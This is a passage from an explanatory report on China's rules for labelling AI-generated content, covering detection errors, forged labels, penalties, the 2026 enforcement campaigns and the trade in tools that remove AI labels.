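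Rewriting also dilutes the signal. If someone replaces half of the 1,000 words with ordinary writing, the expected count falls from 600 to 550. The detector could still detect the signal in a long essay, but the same revision would leave too little of it to classify a short post. This partly explains why the CAC thought hidden marks in text were still too difficult to require.

Detectors that look for the general style of AI writing do not need a watermark. But a working group at Renmin University of China's law school warns in *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* (2026) that these detectors can flag human writing that resembles a model's and miss AI writing that a person has revised. The group judges that detection results are not yet certain enough to serve as legal proof. It recommends more research on marks that suit short texts, and a public service where people could find the detectors for known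 watermarks.

Human reviewers are not an obvious remedy. The Renmin group cites one experiment in which people identified AI-generated images correctly about 62% of the time, when guessing would give roughly 50%. It also cites a study in which people recognised only 10% of AI texts and 17% of human ones. The study probably offered more categories than "human" and "AI", since guessing between those two would again give about 50%. These two recognition rates don't show how often a platform's moderators make mistakes.

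### What detection errors do to the notices

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many wrong notices, because most of the files it examines may be genuine. Suppose Riverbank receives 10,000 uploads, of which 1,000 are AI-generated and 9,000 are genuine. The numbers in this example are invented.

Of the 1,000 AI uploads, 500 still have their metadata and get the firm notice. Users declare another 200, which get the "may be" notice. The detector finds 210 of the remaining 300, or 70%, and the other 90 appear without any notice.

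The detector also checks the 9,000 genuine uploads and, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, wrongly flags 90 of them. Riverbank therefore shows 300 "suspected" notices, and only 210 of them (70%) are correct, even though the detector is right about 99% of the genuine files.

Better metadata would help viewers overall but make the "suspected" notice less reliable. The table keeps the same detector and assumes that users declare 40% of the AI uploads that arrive without metadata:

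| AI uploads with metadata | Declared | Correctly suspected | Unmarked | "Suspected" notices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 420 | 180 | 82% |
| 500 | 200 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| 800 | 80 | 84 | 36 | 48% |

With 800 labels intact, far fewer AI uploads go unmarked, but more than half of the "suspected" notices are wrong. This is because the detector, which is as accurate as before, has fewer AI files to find while the number of genuine files stays the same. Riverbank would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.4% to bring the share of correct notices back to 70%. A platform that improves its metadata handling should therefore recheck its detection threshold too.

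The 90 people with wrongly flagged work need a way to object. The Renmin group proposes that anyone whose interests a detection result affects should have a right to contest it, first with whoever made the identification and then in court, and that a party at fault for a wrong identification should pay for the harm. These are proposals for future rules. In the meantime, a platform can at least record what triggered each notice so that it can explain to artists why their work was flagged.

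### Forged labels on genuine content

Unlike a detection error, a forged label is deliberate, and it can lead a platform to put the firmest notice on a genuine upload. Article 6 requires Riverbank to check whether the metadata contains an implicit label, but does not expressly require it to check who wrote the label. If the landlord from the earlier example adds an unsigned "AIGC" string to the metadata of the tenant's real video of a flooded stairwell, a platform that only reads the field will tell viewers that the video is AI-generated.

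Suppose 50 of the 9,000 genuine uploads have forged labels of this kind. Riverbank would then show 550 firm notices, and one in eleven would be false. A better AI detector would not correct the false notices if Riverbank stops checking as soon as it finds metadata.

A forged string does more damage than a false declaration because the rules treat it as stronger evidence. Under Article 6, a false declaration leads only to a "may be" label.

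Riverbank can reduce the risk by checking any signature and, when someone disputes the notice, asking the named provider whether the content number matches the file. It can also compare the metadata with the results of a watermark check. If LanternPaint marks all its pictures and its detector finds no watermark in a supposedly original download, Riverbank has reason to doubt the metadata. A missing watermark is much weaker evidence if the file is a heavily compressed copy. Finding a watermark isn't conclusive either, because someone who can reproduce the signal could add it to a genuine photograph.

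## How the ban is enforced

Article 10 bans tampering, but the Measures set no fine for it. Article 13 requires the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities to deal with breaches under existing laws, regulations and departmental rules. The drafters had little choice but to rely on existing penalties, because China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create administrative penalties, and the Measures are a normative document, which ranks below all of these.

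The 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions are formal rules and could have included a modest fine, but their Article 22 also refers to other laws. An authority that wants to fine someone for removing a label must therefore find another law that the conduct breaks.

### Which penalties could apply

The table lists the most likely enforcement route for each party. Only the route in the fourth row concerns labelling itself, while the others are used to punish other conduct that often accompanies a missing label.

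| Party | Conduct | Law | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Deliberately spreads a false report of a disaster | Public Security Administration Punishments Law | Up to 10 days' detention and a fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
| User who runs a business | Misleads buyers about a product | Anti-Unfair Competition Law | A fine of up to 2 million yuan in serious cases |
| Seller of removal tools | Knowingly helps customers commit online crimes, in serious circumstances | Criminal Law, Article 287-2 | Up to three years in prison, a fine, or both |
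| Generation provider | Fails to label its output | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023), Article 21 | A warning, public criticism or an order to correct; suspension of the service if it refuses or the case is serious |
| Platform | Fails to remove content that laws or regulations prohibit | Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | A fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, rising to 2 million in serious cases and 10 million in the gravest |

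The amendment raised the maximum fine for a platform that fails to remove prohibited content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan. But a missing label does not by itself make content prohibited. An unlabelled AI video of a cat on a skateboard breaks only the labelling rules. An invented video of a burning shopping centre is unlawful even if it is labelled, because it is a false report. The largest fines are therefore much easier to apply to harmful content than to a missing label.

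The restaurant owner who erases "AI generated" from a picture of a dish is fairly easy to penalise, because presenting the picture as a photograph misleads customers about the food. A market regulator could act on that without deciding whether the owner removed the label "maliciously". The landlord who puts a false label on a tenant's video of a flooded stairwell is harder to penalise. The landlord has clearly breached Article 10, but is not advertising anything and has not reported a false disaster, so none of the fines in the table obviously applies.

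Sellers of removal tools are also hard to fine. Under the Cybersecurity Law, people who publish information online about fraud and other illegal activities face fines starting at 10,000 yuan and possible detention. This provision might cover an advertisement that offers to make fake damage photographs pass as real for refund claims, but it fits less well when the advertisement offers only to "remove AI marks" and mentions no illegal purpose.

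### The February 2026 notice

The CAC announced a labelling crackdown on 12 February 2026, five months after the Measures took effect. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Yonnex Li, 2026) calls it the first major enforcement action disclosed since labelling became mandatory. According to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, the authorities penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 pieces of content.

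The notice gives examples in five groups, which the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree reproduces in its monthly AI digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The first four concern content that accounts published without a label:

- Accounts on Weibo, Kuaishou and Bilibili attracted viewers with invented scenes, such as a dog rescuing a baby at a railway station and another dog defusing a bomb.
- Others cloned the faces and voices of athletes, actors, presenters and business people, or sold unauthorised greeting videos from celebrities.
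- Accounts on Douyin and Kuaishou published pictures and videos of fires that never happened.
- Some remade children's cartoon characters in violent or disturbing scenes, including one with a pregnant Ultraman, the Japanese superhero.

The fifth group concerns tampering. Accounts on Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle-sharing platform known abroad as RedNote, published tutorials and software for removing AI labels. One post promoted a "magic tool" for removing the watermark from pictures from Doubao. Shops on Taobao, on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and on the discount site Pinduoduo sold similar tutorials and software, and also removal services.

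All the cases in this group involve people who supplied tools or services for removing labels, which a clause of Article 10 bans. None concerns a user who removed a label from their own file. Suppliers are easier to find because they advertise, and one shop may have hundreds of customers. A regulator can also infer a supplier's purpose from the advertisement, but it may have no evidence of why a particular user's picture lacks a label.

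The reported sanctions were mild. Merits & Tree's digest says the accounts were "dealt with" (处置) and the goods taken off sale, but mentions no fine, confiscated income or police investigation. "Dealt with" can mean anything from a temporary restriction to closure, so some of the 13,421 accounts may not have been deleted. Neither TechNode nor the digest gives the number of accounts or shops in the fifth group.

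The accounts were dealt with 依法依约, "according to law and agreement", so the sanctions rested on both the law and the platforms' contracts with their users. A platform can close an account or remove a product for breaking its terms of service, even if no statute sets a penalty for removing labels. It doesn't have to prove malice unless its terms require that.

Xiaohongshu soon tightened its own rules. TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (13 February 2026) describes severe penalties for tutorials that encourage people to remove AI labels. The platform would also label undeclared AI posts it detected and show them to fewer people. Reduced reach may matter more than a regulator's warning to creators who depend on views.

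### The trade in removal tools

The February takedowns did not end the trade. In June, the *Southern Metropolis Daily* investigation *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (Xiong Runmiao, 2026) found dozens of removal products on a second-hand marketplace, most costing between 1 and 10 yuan. A tutorial led the reporters to an app that was presented as a teleprompter but contained many functions for removing watermarks and signs of AI generation. The app cost 19.8 yuan a month or 198 yuan a year, and users were paid for recruiting new members.

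The reporters bought two tools, subscribed to the app and generated pictures of handmade jewellery for an invented brand. They posted the original pictures on several social platforms without declaring them as AI-generated, and each platform added an AI notice within ten minutes. When they processed the pictures with the tools and reposted them, no notices appeared, even on a picture that had originally carried a visible "AI生成" mark. Within days the account had gained several followers, and someone had asked how to buy the earrings.

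The test shows that a cheap tool could defeat the checks on those platforms in June 2026, but not how often such tools work. It covered a few sets of pictures, and Xiong does not name the platforms or report a success rate. Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a Shenzhen compliance company, told the paper that the tools use crude methods and would not erase a true hidden watermark. He may be right, but the reporters did not test his claim. A hidden watermark would also help only where the provider had added one and the platform could read it.

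The experts in the article say platforms' first checks rely mainly on metadata because inspecting the pixels of every upload would be expensive and slow. A seller therefore only has to defeat these first checks, and can update the product when a platform improves them.

Some sellers describe their products as ordinary photo editors or as tools that make duplicate pictures look different. Chen Qiugu, a lawyer in Shenzhen, told Xiong that a tool advertised with phrases like "remove AI", "anti-detection" or "pass review" goes well beyond general editing software, and that such advertising shows malicious intent. This is a workable way to decide which tools Article 10 bans, because an investigator can judge the advertisement without knowing what each customer planned. However, it is one lawyer's opinion, and a careful seller could avoid those phrases.

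Chen adds that sellers may commit a crime if they know that customers are using their tools for fraud, false rumours or forged evidence, and the circumstances are serious. The most likely charge is helping information network crimes (third row of the table above). A 2019 judicial interpretation treats the circumstances as serious if, for example, the seller helped three or more people or earned at least 10,000 yuan illegally. At 10 yuan a sale, that would take 1,000 sales. Proving what the seller knew is probably harder, since someone who sells a cheap download to strangers may never learn what they do with it.

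The CAC launched a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists weak labelling among the subjects of the first phase. Xiong reports that the campaign's priorities included tutorials and services for removing labels, and that the authorities had already dealt with a number of people who supplied them.

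The CAC's notice on the first phase, published on 6 July, reports that more than 1,300 "AI goods" were taken off sale. These may well include removal tools, but the notice does not give their share. It also says Huawei added a special labelling check to its app store's review. Such a check could keep out generators that fail to label their output, but it would catch an app like the "teleprompter" only if reviewers looked beyond the app's description.

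### The action against ByteDance

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products for failing to label AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as the video editor Jianying, the Chinese version of CapCut; Maoxiang, or Catbox, where users create and talk to virtual characters; and Jimeng AI, a generation service known abroad as Dreamina. The CAC did not have to show malice because the case concerned missing labels, not tampering.

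The authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the failures and issued warnings. They also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. The public reports do not establish whether the CAC fined those individuals.

TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI and the labelling rules as the legal basis for the penalties. The CAC therefore treats a labelling failure as a possible breach of the Cybersecurity Law, although none of these reports identifies the article it applied. A provider cannot safely assume that a warning under the Interim Measures is the worst outcome.

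ByteDance has overlapping duties because it makes the tools and also runs Douyin, where many of the resulting videos appear. The CAC's action named only the tools, which makes sense if the fault was already in the files when the tools produced them.

### What the official totals count

Chinese authorities published several more totals in 2026, and it would be easy to read them as a measure of tampering. They count different things:

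| Announced | Accounts | Content and products | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 13,421 penalised | More than 543,000 items removed | Unlabelled AI content, much of it false; removal tools are one of five groups |
| 21 March | More than 3,400 suspended | More than 37,000 videos removed; more than 600,000 labelled | AI content, invented drama and staged marketing in short videos |
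| Early May | More than 98,000 removed | Not given | AI content without proper labels |
| 6 July | More than 26,000 dealt with | More than 6 million items removed; more than 14,000 AI products dealt with | First phase of the AI misuse campaign, including unregistered models and data poisoning |
| 2 September | More than 49,000 dealt with | More than 5.61 million items removed; more than 2,400 sites and apps dealt with | Second phase, on false, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors |

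The March figures come from MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) and cover about a month's work by six large platforms. The May figure is less reliable because it comes from a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), which does not say what period it covers. The 98,000 accounts may include some from February, so the two numbers should not be added.

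The CAC's September notice gives 5.61 million as the number of items removed in the second phase of the nationwide campaign. Xinhua's English report presents that figure as the result of the whole campaign, but the first phase had already removed more than 6 million items. The two phases together therefore removed more than 11.6 million.

None of the seven groups of cases in the September notice is about label removal. The fines it mentions concern AI agents that produced sexual content or material harmful to minors, and whose operators refused to correct the problem. Some of the other cases may still have involved label removal. For example, an account that used a cloned celebrity face to sell goods might have removed the label first, but the CAC would have listed the case under impersonation.

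The March figures suggest that platforms usually correct a missing label rather than punish the uploader. Platforms added about 16 labels for every video they removed and about 176 for every account they suspended. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures* (2026) dates the CAC's short-video notice to 10 July. That notice reports more than a million labels added or corrected, which also suggests that platforms favour correction.

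Correction on this scale is sensible if most people forgot to declare their videos, but someone who removed a label on purpose may face no consequence beyond the platform restoring it. Neither figure is a compliance rate, and a rising number of corrections could mean that more people ignore the rules or that platforms have become better at finding videos they previously missed.

### People harmed by missing or wrong labels

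Takedowns do little for someone who has already lost money. *网店3个月内遭遇9起AI造假退款!强制标识背后的两难困局*, a report by the state broadcaster's website, describes a family in Jiaxing who sell citrus fruit online. Within three months, nine buyers sent pictures of rotten, shrivelled or worm-eaten fruit and demanded refunds without returning the goods. The owner's daughter, Chen Xiaowei, noticed what looked like the remains of a cropped watermark in the corner of one picture.

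She sent the platform the suspicious pictures and the videos her father records as he packs each box. The platform rejected her appeal for lack of evidence, and its customer service said it could not determine whether AI had made the pictures. It advised her to negotiate with the buyers, but most had blocked the shop. Going to the police was not realistic either, because the orders totalled less than 1,000 yuan, below the threshold for a fraud case.

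The cropped mark does not prove that the buyer used AI. Even if it did, Article 10 would not get the family's money back, since it provides no compensation and no procedure for obtaining the provider's records. The family could sue the buyers for the price of the fruit, but nine small claims against people they cannot reach would probably cost more than the family recovered.

If the refunds are too small to count as criminal fraud, it is also difficult to charge the seller of the removal tool with helping a crime. A tool could cause great harm through thousands of small deceptions even if no single customer's conduct is serious enough to prosecute.

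People whose genuine work receives an AI notice have no right of appeal under the Measures, an omission that *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* criticizes, but contract law can give them some protection. In a case that the Beijing Internet Court published in September 2025, a platform had hidden a user's post and suspended the account because its software classified the text as undeclared AI writing. The court held that the platform owed the user a reasonable explanation of the automated result, found that it had not given one, and ordered it to withdraw the penalty.

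The Beijing ruling concerned a platform's mistake, not tampering, but the same argument could help the tenant whose real video carries a forged label. The tenant could ask the platform for the evidence for its notice. If the only evidence is an unsigned line of metadata, the tenant could argue that this does not justify telling viewers the video is AI-generated. The tenant's case is weaker than the Beijing one because Article 6 directs platforms to rely on that metadata. A court would have to decide whether a platform that followed the article should also have checked who wrote the label.
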